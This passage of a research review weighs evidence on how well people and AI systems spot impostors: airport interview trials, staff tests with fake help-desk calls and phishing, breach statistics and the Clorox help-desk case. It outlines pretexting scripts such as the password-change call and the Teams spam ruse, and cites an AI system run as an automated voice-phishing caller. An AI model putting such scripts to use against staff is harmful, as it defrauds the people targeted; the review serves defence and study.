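| | Suspicious signs | Controlled Cognitive Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 27 | 10 |
| Words spoken by the passenger | 26 | 203 |
| Pieces of information revealed | 1 | 18 |
| Average length | 2.45 minutes | 3.12 minutes |
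| Mock passengers caught | under 5% | 66% |

The difference in length was not statistically significant. One passenger screened by the standard method told the researchers, "I could have been lying and how would he know".

The agents apparently didn't achieve their high detection rate by becoming suspicious of everybody. Bower reports that agents using either method marked less than 1 percent of actual passengers as deceptive. Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* reports that, among genuine passengers who later agreed to take part in the study, the figure was 3 percent for the new method and about the same for the old one. The two figures describe different groups of travellers, and neither is strictly a false alarm rate, since nobody knows how many of the people flagged really were lying about something.

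Even with the less favourable figure of 3 percent, the new method did far better than anything in the laboratory studies of passive listening. Catching 66 percent of liars while flagging 3 percent of honest people gives a d′ of about 2.3, compared with an average of 0.24 in those studies and at most 0.2 for the standard method. At these rates, a help desk with 10 impostors among 1,000 callers would catch six or seven of them and flag about 30 genuine callers. Roughly 18 percent of the flagged callers would be impostors, compared with 1.2 percent for clerks who only listened.

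Two things make the result somewhat less convincing. Ormerod and Dando invented the method and have a commercial interest in it, since a company named after it markets their products. The agents who used it had also just had two weeks of training, which could have made them more attentive regardless of its content. But that extra attention usually fades, and the slides show detection rising from 63.4 percent in January to 74.1 percent in June.

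Other researchers had reservations. Mark Frank, a psychologist quoted by Bower, pointed out that the mock passengers risked neither arrest nor public shame, so they may have shown fewer signs of nerves than real criminals would. This is a fair criticism of the airport comparison, because the old method depended on such signs, but it matters less for phone calls, where a pretexter risks little. In Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, wanted more validation before anyone adopted the method. Levine called the results "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value and thought airports should start using the method immediately, though he doubted that the interviews were as easy for honest passengers as the researchers believed.

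Passengers did not seem to mind the new interview. Dando and Ormerod surveyed 60 people screened by each method. Those who had the new interview rated it 4.48 out of 5 for enjoyment, compared with 3.06 for the old one, and found it no less acceptable. The sample was small, and the people surveyed were genuine passengers on their way to a flight. An employee locked out of his account just before a deadline may have less patience for questions about his commute.

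### Reading people or obtaining facts?

In all three cases, people did better largely because they had better information, rather than because they were skilled at reading people. In Levine's second experiment, the experts were only about four percentage points ahead of untrained viewers who saw the same interviews. In the context experiments, the only thing that changed was what the listeners knew. And withholding evidence can only help an interviewer who has some.

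The airport trial fits this explanation less well. The agents had no file on the passengers and, with only three minutes, had little time to look up details such as bus routes. Security Magazine reports that they were looking for a change in the answers, such as becoming shorter, evasive or erratic, and were not necessarily interested in whether the answers were accurate. So they were judging passengers by their manner, but only after asking a question that posed different problems for a liar and an honest person.

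That is consistent with Hartwig and Bond's finding that listeners use the available cues fairly well but the cues are weak. A good question can produce a stronger cue. The skill lies more in devising the question than in interpreting the face or voice of the person answering. The trial can't show exactly which part of the method produced the result, because it compared two complete packages that differed in the training, the questions and how much passengers said.

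Questions about facts can help expose a liar even when nobody checks the answers. As Ormerod explains it to Inside Science, the liar realises that he ought to know the answer and that the agent knows it too. He could invent a bus route, but the agent might have taken that bus. The method therefore relies partly on a bluff, which may be weaker over the phone because a caller can search the web before replying, as a traveller standing at a desk can't. The caller can also hang up, find the answer and try again. Agents kept catching mock passengers who made several attempts, but each interview used new questions. A help desk that asks everyone the same three questions would lose that advantage.

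A clerk can catch a false story more easily by asking a question whose answer is already on file and that an outsider can't find. The clerk then doesn't have to decide whether a pause means guilt or a bad line, and the question becomes more like a formal identity check. Without such a record, the clerk has to rely on how the caller reacts. The main evidence that this can work on impostors comes from one trial of trained agents, run by the people who devised the method.

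## How often did staff give way when testers posed as someone else?

The agents in the airport trial had two weeks of training before they met a mock passenger, far more than most employees get. Auditors and researchers have tested ordinary staff by contacting them at work under a false identity and asking for something they should refuse. The share who gave way ranged from well under 1 percent to more than 70 percent, largely because the testers differed in what they asked for, how they asked and whom they counted.

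### Password calls at the US tax agency

In 2001, 2004 and 2007, auditors phoned employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and asked them to change their password to one the caller suggested. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) describes the 2004 test. The auditors said they were from the IT help desk and needed help to correct a network problem. They asked for the employee's username, then asked the employee to switch temporarily to the suggested password. An employee who did both had given the caller what they needed to log in as that employee. The auditors thought a disgruntled colleague could exploit this more easily than an outsider, whom the agency's network defences might still stop.

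In 2001, 71 of 100 employees agreed to the testers' request. In 2004, 35 of 100 did, and in 2007, according to CBS News' *Official*, 61 of 102 did. The 95 percent intervals, the ranges of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well, are 61 to 79 percent for 2001, 26 to 45 percent for 2004 and 50 to 69 percent for 2007. The 2004 interval doesn't overlap with either of the others, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall and the later rise.

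These intervals account only for chance in random sampling, and the 2004 sample wasn't random. The auditors used their own judgment to pick 100 people from the 68,083 who had network access and worked outside the IT and security departments. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, the chairman's office applied the 2007 rate to the whole agency and concluded that almost 60,000 of its 100,000 employees and contractors were susceptible to hackers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 102 calls, and it treats susceptibility as a fixed trait, although less than three years earlier the rate had been 35 percent.

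Some of the 35 people who complied in 2004 said they didn't know about social engineering or the rules for protecting passwords. Others said they were happy to help once the caller mentioned the help desk, or that the call seemed legitimate because they were having network problems. A large office nearly always has a few people with network problems, so a pretexter who makes enough calls will reach one of them.

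Some employees took a precaution but still gave way. Some doubted the caller and sought external verification by looking for his name in the agency's address book. The name wasn't there, because the auditors had invented it, but these employees changed their passwords anyway. Others hesitated until their manager approved the request. The manager presumably knew only what the employee had passed on, so the approval added a second opinion but no new evidence.

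Ignorance of the rules can't explain much of this. The agency made all staff acknowledge its password rules before getting access to any system, and again every year. The rules forbade revealing a password to anyone, whatever that person's position. The auditors wrote that some employees later admitted they had known this. Datamation quoted a spokesman for the auditors who went further: "Most everyone knew they weren't supposed to do it."

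In 2007, only eight of the 102 employees (8 percent, with an interval of 4 to 15 percent) contacted the auditors or the agency's security staff to ask whether the call was genuine. Agency rules required employees to report such calls, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007). Of the 41 who didn't comply with the caller's request, at least 33 didn't tell anyone who could have warned their colleagues.

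Even at the 2004 rate, the lowest of the three, a caller who tried five employees would have had an 88 percent chance of getting at least one password, if the answers were independent. If each employee had an 8 percent chance of checking with security, the chance that none of the five did would be about two in three.

### Software and office keys at a Dutch university

The tests with software, office keys and network credentials that CREST describes took place at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues report that four students phoned 48 researchers there on an ordinary Monday. They called PhD students, postdocs and assistant and associate professors in one building, but left out full professors and support staff to limit disruption.

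The student told each researcher that a malicious program was making their computer send spam. The student also said that this was nothing to be ashamed of, that three other people had fixed the problem that morning, and that it would take two or three minutes. The researcher had to visit a website, enter their employee number, download a program and run it. In the unwarned group, 12 of the 26 people (46 percent) did so.

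One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about how scammers work and how to respond, and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." One of the 11 people warned a week earlier complied, compared with six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier.

These percentages are very rough because each group had only 11 people. The 95 percent confidence interval is 2 to 38 percent for the one-week group and 28 to 79 percent for the two-week group. One more compliant researcher would have doubled the one-week rate. Bullée and his colleagues reported a significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.022), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

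The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned. They had warned about two-thirds of the people they might call, but only 22 of the 48 were counted as warned. People who remember security leaflets may be more careful to begin with, so this method should have made the warning look more effective than it was. That makes the poor result after two weeks even more discouraging.

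For *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Among employees who had received no warning, 62.5 percent handed over their keys, compared with 37.0 percent of those who had been warned. The percentages fit 45 of 72 unwarned employees and 17 of 46 warned ones. Half the visitors tried to sound authoritative, but it made no difference. According to the University of Twente, employees often handed over a whole set of keys, including their home and car keys.

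Bullée later reported larger samples in his doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*. Among 92 people phoned about the software, 40 percent of the unwarned and 17.2 percent of the warned complied. Warned people still complied less often in this larger phone sample, but the earlier figure of 9.1 percent was not repeated. Among 162 people asked for keys, 58.6 percent of the unwarned and 37.0 percent of the warned complied. Bullée also emailed 593 employees to ask for personal details, and 19.3 percent complied when the greeting was generic, compared with 28.9 percent when the email was personalised.

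The university also reports that, before the tests, every employee interviewed said they would never install software in this way, and 97 percent said they would never give a stranger their key. An organisation can't measure its exposure by asking staff how they would behave.

### What made recorded calls work

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) compared different stories on a much larger scale. An automated system rang 3,000 work phones belonging to staff and faculty at Arizona State University, with 300 phones assigned to each of ten recorded messages. Some messages said that the IRS was about to sue or had an unclaimed tax return. Others came from an invented university payroll office and said that the employee had to update their tax information before the next payday or was due a bonus. People who pressed 1 to continue were then asked for the last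 four digits of their Social Security number, which identity thieves can use.

Of the people called, 256 pressed 1 and 148 entered at least one digit. The researchers did not record the digits, so they couldn't tell whether people had given their real number. They removed the 37 who later said they had not believed the call, which left 111 "possibly tricked", or 3.7 percent of the phones dialled. The rate ranged from 0.33 percent for the unclaimed tax return to 10.33 percent for a payroll call that displayed the invented office's name.

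Posing as part of the university made the biggest difference. When no caller name was displayed, 39 of 600 people fell for calls claiming to be from the university's payroll office, compared with three of 600 for similar calls claiming to be from the IRS. The payroll calls also used a local area code and these IRS calls a Washington one, but that explains only part of the gap. When a fake IRS call came from a local number, six of 300 people fell for it, compared with 21 of 300 for the payroll call that threatened people's wages.

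The comparison by Tu and his colleagues is much less clear than their summary, which presents false caller ID as the key factor. Calls that displayed the office's name tricked 31 people in 300, compared with 21 in 300 for calls that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the same IRS story, calls from a toll-free number tricked 12 people, while calls from a Washington number tricked two.

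People who rejected the IRS calls mostly said that the agency doesn't ring people like that, or that they already knew about the scam. This fits the Dutch fraud survey, in which most people who escaped a fraud had recognised it. People who believed the payroll calls said that they wanted their pay or bonus, or that they trusted their work phone. Several thought the call had come from a university number, although none of the calls had. The university publishes its payroll calendar, so a real impostor could also have mentioned the next payday.

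In all, 112 recipients rang the number back and heard the same recording. This could not have verified the call, because the testers controlled the number. The organisation noticed more than most individuals did. Staff at the journalism school identified the calls as a scam within three hours and soon emailed a warning to their colleagues. The university's telephone office also began blocking some of the calls, but only because they were overloading the lines.

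### Closer to the help desk

The tax-agency, Twente and Arizona tests reversed the usual roles at a help desk. The testers claimed to be offering help or carrying out official business, and the employees had to protect their own passwords, keys or personal details. A help desk worker protects other people's accounts, expects requests from strangers and has a procedure for checking who they are.

Tests of people in that position are rarer. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* gives the headline result of a later audit at the tax agency, which found that phone staff released confidential information without properly authenticating the caller in 16 percent of cases. The callers may all have been genuine, so this figure measures how often staff skipped or mishandled the check, not how often they accepted an impostor. In a study of SIM swaps, testers asked phone companies to move a customer's number to a new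 SIM card, and 39 of 50 attempts succeeded.

Tu and his colleagues also cite a test in which 50 employees were phoned by female coworkers who asked for their online banking usernames and passwords, and 32 percent gave them. The employees already knew the callers, so the test shows how far people trust a coworker, but not whether they can spot an impostor.

State auditors in Michigan sent 5,000 employees a fake email, and nearly a third opened it, according to *Audit* (2018) from SBAM, the state's small-business association. CBS News reported that the test was covert and concerned an expired password. Opening an email gives away much less than changing a password, so a rate of nearly a third is less alarming here than it would be at the tax agency.

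Companies also hire penetration testers to try to break in. Success rates with a known number of attempts are hard to find, presumably because the results belong to the client. An account of such tests in Compact suggests that they are more demanding than most academic studies. The testers spend about 90 percent of their time on preparation, learning about the organisation and its employees, whereas the Twente callers used one script for everybody. Studies that use scripted cold calls may therefore underestimate what a determined pretexter can achieve.

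*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* cites a figure from Cofense, which sells simulated phishing tests to businesses. People clicked, opened attachments or did something else risky in 12 percent of 135 million test emails in 2017 and 2018. Cofense has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, but academics found a similar rate at a university that used its platform.

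### Does training help?

Training seems to do little unless it is recent and describes the trick the impostor will use. The tax agency's results fit this pattern. The agency held a security awareness week from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and when the auditors tested employees that December, 35 percent gave way. Within two days of the calls, the agency sent all employees an alert, and it later added social engineering to its compulsory annual training. By 2007 the rate was back up to 60 percent. The reminders may have worked and then worn off, as the leaflets at Twente apparently did. But the auditors rang different people each time, and the callers may have become more persuasive.

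The largest trials of training concern email. In embedded training, an organisation sends its staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks on a link sees a page that explains the mistake. These trials are only indirect evidence about pretexting, because clicking on a link differs from granting a request after a conversation. Their advantage is that they had thousands of participants and assigned the training at random.

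For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich studied 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails and gave embedded training to a random half. The trained half did worse, with 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password (roughly 4.6 percent of the emails sent to them), compared with 2,155 (3.7 percent) in the other half.

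The training may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 employees completed the survey. The training was voluntary, so people could close the page at once.

Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a detailed one. People saw the warning just as they had to decide, so they had no time to forget it. But the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails. A real filter would sometimes flag genuine messages, and staff might learn to ignore its warnings.

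In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that embedded training had a small benefit. Their eight-month trial included 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked a simulated phishing link, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

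The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the vacation email, which fooled 31.0 percent of the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent of each trained group. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked on at least one bad link.

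The results were poor partly because few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people finished the material less than a quarter of the time. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more conscientious anyway.

Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked, even in the first month afterwards. The course covered security broadly, whereas the Twente leaflet dealt specifically with scams and came with a physical reminder.

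Falling for a test may make people more likely to fall for the next one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who hadn't. Much of that gap is because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

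Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking without being harmed. The page's design seemed to matter, since the increase largely disappeared when the page discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, or explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

Most of the benefit of embedded training may come from the reminder it provides. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by the Zurich group, found that embedded training slightly reduced later failures, but no more than an email warning of the consequences of failing again.

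Reviews of training can look more encouraging. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a meta-analysis that found a fairly large average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. However, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on participants' own reports. Knowledge is a poor substitute for behaviour as a measure, since the tax-agency employees knew the password rule and still broke it.

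Clear instructions about what to protect may help more than general awareness. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned people playing employees. Four groups received increasingly explicit instructions about protecting sensitive information. The odds of a successful attack fell by nearly half from each group to the next, but some attacks still succeeded. Actual employees might do worse, because these participants had just read their instructions and had no real job to distract them.

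### Why the rates don't average

The table lists the tests on staff. The year is when the test took place or, if that is unknown, when it was published. Brackets show 95 percent intervals for the smaller tests and the recorded calls.

| Study | Year | Role tested | Request | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration | 2001 | Tax-agency employees | Phone: change password to the caller's | 100 | 71% (61–79%) |
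| Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration | 2004 | Tax-agency employees | Phone: give username and change password | 100 | 35% (26–45%) |
| Same auditors, reported by CBS News | 2007 | Tax-agency employees | Phone: give username and change password | 102 | 60% (50–69%) |
| Bullée and colleagues, unwarned | 2016 | University researchers | Phone: install software | 26 | 46% (29–65%) |
| Bullée and colleagues, warned one week before | 2016 | University researchers | Phone: install software | 11 | 9% (2–38%) |
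| Bullée and colleagues, warned two weeks before | 2016 | University researchers | Phone: install software | 11 | 55% (28–79%) |
| Bullée and colleagues, unwarned | 2015 | University employees | In person: hand over office keys | 72 | 62.5% (51–73%) |
| Bullée and colleagues, warned | 2015 | University employees | In person: hand over office keys | 46 | 37% (25–51%) |
| Bullée | 2017 | University employees | Email: send personal details | 593 | 19.3% generic, 28.9% personalised |
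| Tu and colleagues | 2017 | University staff and faculty | Recorded call: enter part of Social Security number | 3,000 | 3.7% (3.1–4.4%) |
| Test cited by Tu and colleagues | 2010 | Employees, called by colleagues | Phone: give online banking login | 50 | 32% (21–46%) |
| Michigan auditors, reported by SBAM | 2018 | State employees | Email: open the message | 5,000 | Nearly a third |
| Lain and colleagues | 2019–20 | Company employees | Email: enter password or run code in an attachment | 117,864 | 4.1% |
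| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | Health-care employees | Email: click a link | About 148,000 | 1.8–30.8%, depending on the email |
| Hydari and colleagues | 2016–20 | University employees | Email: click a link | 192,840 | 12.5% |

An average of these rates would not describe any real workplace. If every attempt counted equally, the average would almost entirely reflect the three big email studies, which account for about 459,000 attempts, compared with only about 3,500 for the tests by phone and in person. Counting every row equally would give 11 researchers in Twente as much weight as 14,733 employees of a large company.

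The studies also count attempts differently. The Arizona rate of 3.7 percent is a share of all phones dialled, and it is low partly because most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 111 (43 percent) were possibly tricked, but that rate is skewed upward because people who pressed 1 had already shown some interest. The tax auditors counted only employees who received the call, so a comparable Arizona rate would probably lie between 3.7 and 43 percent.

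A simple adjustment for the medium would not make the rates comparable either. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), which tested people's responses to sample messages and calls, 6.6 percent of the phone attempts succeeded, compared with 48.3 percent of the emails. But at Twente, the phone call worked better than the email. The stories and requests also differed, so neither study shows that one medium is generally more dangerous.

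### The genuine requests that nobody tested

None of the tests in the table measured how often staff refuse genuine requests. This matters little at the tax agency, because the rules forbade employees to share their password with anyone, so they could refuse every request for it without turning away a legitimate one. This also made their task easier than that of a help desk worker, who has to say yes to nearly every caller.

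The omission matters more for judging whether a warning helps. At Twente, the warning reduced the share of people who gave up their keys by about 25 percentage points. It may also have made people less helpful to honest strangers, just as warnings in the laboratory made listeners disbelieve more true statements. At the help desk with 10 impostors among 1,000 callers, a warning with the same effect would stop two or three more impostors. If it also made staff one percentage point more likely to refuse a genuine caller, they would turn away about ten more employees.

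The Zurich study gives some evidence of how often staff suspect genuine messages. Apart from the simulated emails, staff reported 7,191 messages as suspicious, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. This doesn't give a false refusal rate, because nobody counted the genuine emails staff received, and reporting an email is not the same as refusing a request. The mistaken reports made little extra work for the company because software sorted most of the reports, leaving its IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to examine. A help desk worker who suspects a caller needs a similarly easy way to refer the request to someone who can check it, and the caller may be a real employee waiting on the line for a password.

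## What do breach and fraud statistics add?

Breach and fraud statistics describe real attackers and losses, but they mostly cover attacks that worked. Nobody knows how many employees real pretexters approached, whereas the people who tested staff knew that number for their own tests.

### How Verizon counts pretexting

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual survey of security failures by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including over 22,000 breaches. An incident harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's information, and a breach is an incident known to have disclosed data to someone unauthorised.

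Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic investigators, send cases to Verizon. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases, converts everything to a common format and discards most records with too little detail. It also leaves out attacks on individuals that did no harm to an organisation's information.

Verizon defines pretexting more narrowly than "using an invented identity or story". It counts an attack as pretexting only when the attacker responds to the victim, by phone or in an exchange of messages. An email from a fake finance director would count as phishing if the impostor just sent it and waited, and as pretexting once the impostor started to reply.

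In one common version, the attacker signs an employee up for so much spam that their inbox becomes unusable. The employee now has a real problem, which makes it convincing when someone claiming to be from the help desk contacts them on Microsoft Teams and offers to fix it if they share access to their computer.

In Verizon's 2025 report, pretexting accounted for 30 percent of social-engineering incidents and phishing for 57 percent, according to the security company DomainTools. In the 2026 report, pretexting was the first step in 6 percent of breaches, or roughly 1,200 cases, and phishing in 16 percent. The 2026 percentages are shares of all breaches except those caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access. That total includes attacks with no social engineering, such as the 31 percent that began with a software flaw, so the change from 30 to 6 percent doesn't show that pretexting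 declined. Phishing featured in 69 percent of the breaches in the 2026 report that involved social engineering.

It isn't clear whether pretexting is becoming more common. Verizon describes its share as roughly unchanged in one passage and as having risen substantially in another. The 2026 report was also the first to track pretexting separately as a way attackers get in, which changed the other figures. The share of breaches that began with stolen or misused credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent, but it would have fallen only to 16 percent under the old categories, so a third of the drop came from relabelling.

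Verizon also found a "human element" in 62 percent of breaches, up from 60 percent the year before. That figure includes breaches in which nobody tricked an employee, such as when an employee sends a file to the wrong address. In the 2025 report, the overlapping components were credential abuse (32 percent), social engineering (23 percent), errors (14 percent) and interaction with malware (7 percent).

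### Two percent or seventy?

Many companies pay for simulated attacks on their own staff, and Verizon collects the results. The median success rate was 1.4 percent for email campaigns and about 2 percent for campaigns by phone call or text message. Verizon correctly describes this as a 40 percent increase, but the difference is only about 0.6 percentage points. The email figure comes from 8,395 campaigns and the phone figure from just 35.

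Keepnet, which sells simulated phone attacks, supplied some of the phone data. Its founder, Ucar (2026), concludes in *2026 Verizon DBIR* that the median employee is roughly 40 percent more likely to fall for a phone scam than an email scam, all else being equal. The data can't support this because they compare the median campaign, not the median employee, and nobody matched the two sets of campaigns for type of organisation or story used. The phone group also mixes calls with texts, so the rate for calls alone could be well above or below 2 percent.

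Even so, 2 percent looks hard to reconcile with the tax-agency tests, in which 35 to 71 percent of employees did what a caller asked. The main difference is probably the effort spent on each person. A simulated campaign can send one message to thousands of people, many of whom will ignore it. The auditors spoke to every employee they counted, and a live caller can respond to doubts and make refusing awkward.

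The auditors also asked for a password change, whereas a typical simulation asks for a click. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because the riskier request succeeded more often. If anything, it suggests that a live conversation is more persuasive than the two rates imply.

Both rates would be useful to an attacker. Someone who texts 100 people with a 2 percent chance of fooling each has an 87 percent chance of fooling at least one, if their responses are independent. Phoning five tax-agency employees at the 2004 rate gives about the same chance. The texts are cheaper to send, but a successful caller gets a password and may attract less attention.

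### The missing denominator

Suppose investigators record 100 cases in which a pretexter fooled a help desk. To calculate how often help desks resist, they also need to know how many pretexters tried. The table shows two possibilities, one where the investigators found every successful pretexter and one where they found only half.

| Attempts | Recorded successes | Impostors stopped, if every success is on record | Impostors stopped, if half are |
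|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 99% |

The same 100 cases could come from help desks that stop nobody or from help desks that stop nearly everybody. Trends are also hard to interpret, because pretexting breaches can increase even as gatekeepers get better at stopping them. If attempts tripled from 1,000 to 3,000 while successes doubled from 100 to 200, the success rate would have fallen from 10 to 6.7 percent.

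Verizon's report counts an event as an incident only if it does some harm, so an impostor whom a clerk turns away doesn't appear in its figures. The report lists 5,302 social-engineering incidents, of which 3,814, or 72 percent, were breaches. Because the figures leave out failed attempts like that one, 72 percent is not the rate at which social engineering works.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that the data include an attack only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and the case met Verizon's criteria and reached a contributor. He suggests using the figures to learn what breaches in an industry usually look like, then using an organisation's own history and test results to judge whether it is more or less exposed than its peers.

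Email filters count some of the failed attacks. Verizon's data on blocked email attacks cover about 3.7 billion messages. Phone calls have no equivalent count unless the clerk who refuses a suspicious caller also reports the call, and few employees did so in the tax agency's 2007 test.

Breach statistics also leave out false refusals. A genuine employee who is locked out of her account for a morning has not suffered a security incident, so her case isn't counted. A help desk that relied only on breach counts could keep tightening its checks without seeing how much they hindered honest callers.

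### Whose cases, and who is counting?

Some successful attacks never enter the statistics because nobody discovers them. Pretexting may be especially easy to miss. Verizon points out that in the Teams attack, the impostor runs no malicious code and often gets in with remote-access tools that the organisation has approved. Security software may therefore not flag the attack.

Pretexting's share of breaches also depends on the mix of cases collected. For the 2026 report, Verizon collected more data in bulk from ransomware gangs' activity and large extortion campaigns, and it acknowledges that such attacks may be overrepresented. If 60 of 1,000 breaches began with pretexting, its share would be 6 percent. Adding 500 breaches of other kinds would cut that to 4 percent without making any help desk safer. Verizon's maximum margin of error for its breach figures, 0.9 percentage points, accounts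 only for chance, not for a skewed selection of cases.

Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 36 percent of the incidents it handled between May 2024 and May 2025 began with social engineering, compared with about 22 percent for phishing and pretexting together in Verizon's data. Both figures could be right about their own cases, because Unit 42 deals with organisations that call in its investigators and counts tricks such as fake system prompts as social engineering.

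A steady share can mislead too. Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, to study 793 users whom Anthropic had sanctioned for malicious activity. Phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in techniques these users sought help with. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, which Verizon takes as a sign that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The share could also stay steady if AI helped every kind of attack equally, even as the number of breaches rose. Verizon also notes that AI may have increased fraud against individuals, which its data don't cover.

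Many of the organisations that supply these statistics sell protection against the attacks they count. Ucar discloses that Keepnet contributed to the Verizon data, then uses the results to recommend that companies add phone simulations, which Keepnet sells. Ucar also writes that help-desk impersonation is now the most common first step in ransomware breaches that begin with social engineering, but bases this on "the cases we see" and gives no count. Selling protection gives contributors a reason to measure threats their products address and to present the results in the most alarming way, though it doesn't make the figures false.

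### What impersonation costs

Loss figures are better evidence of how much a false acceptance can cost than of how often one happens. IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, attackers used social engineering such as posing as help-desk staff in 13 percent of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million. They used phishing by phone call or text in 17 percent, at an average cost of $5.29 million.

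ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes impersonation as a feature of the most damaging breaches. That is doubtful, because if the six million dollars in its own headline is the average for the whole study, breaches involving impersonation cost slightly less than others. They are still very expensive compared with a few minutes spent checking a caller.

The Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center add up the losses reported in complaints, many of which come from individuals whom Verizon leaves out. Their totals don't include losses from victims who never notice the fraud or are too embarrassed to report it.

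### Clorox and its help desk

The Clorox lawsuit describes one failure in much more detail, although Clorox and Cognizant dispute who was to blame. From 2013 to 2023, Cognizant handled Clorox's support for passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* describes the allegation that a criminal posing as an employee got past the identity checks twice in one day in August 2023. Call transcripts show support agents handing over passwords and resetting multifactor authentication.

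The multifactor resets are more serious. Multifactor authentication is supposed to protect an account when a stranger has the password, but it can't if the help desk will reset both for anyone who calls.

Besides checking callers' identity, the desk had to notify the relevant staff after every reset, according to Today's General Counsel. That notice could have exposed an impostor even after a clerk had believed him. According to the complaint, Cognizant was "not duped by any elaborate ploy". If that is right, the clerks never tried to find out who was calling, so better lie detection would have made no difference.

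Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. Distribution Strategy Group's *Cognizant Fires Back as Clorox Blames IT Partner for $380 Million Cyberattack* reports that this includes $49 million in direct remediation costs, and that the attack disrupted manufacturing and delayed shipments. In CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, a Cognizant spokesman blames Clorox's "inept" internal cybersecurity system and says Cognizant did not manage cybersecurity for Clorox.

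Both companies could be partly right. A help desk can let an intruder in, but the damage also depends on how much one stolen account can access and how soon someone notices. The $380 million is therefore a poor measure of how badly the agents performed. The case also doesn't show how many impostors the desk turned away in ten years, just as the Instagram takeovers don't show how many Meta's assistant refused.

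In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but allowed most of the suit to continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling did not settle the central dispute over who was responsible for the damage. Clorox has asked for a jury trial.

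## How do AI models and agents do when someone lies to them?

Tests of AI models count every attempt, including the failed ones that breach statistics miss. Some researchers ask a model to judge whether a statement is true, the same task people get in lie-detection experiments. Others give an AI agent tools and something to guard, then have an impostor ask for it. The agent tests are closer to a gatekeeper's job, but the simpler experiments help explain the agents' results.

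### Telling lies from truth

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. It did best when people described their feelings about friends, where it was right 57.7 percent of the time and called 71.7 percent of the statements true. But in interviews about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the interviewees to be liars. According to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model recognised 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths in one of the studies.

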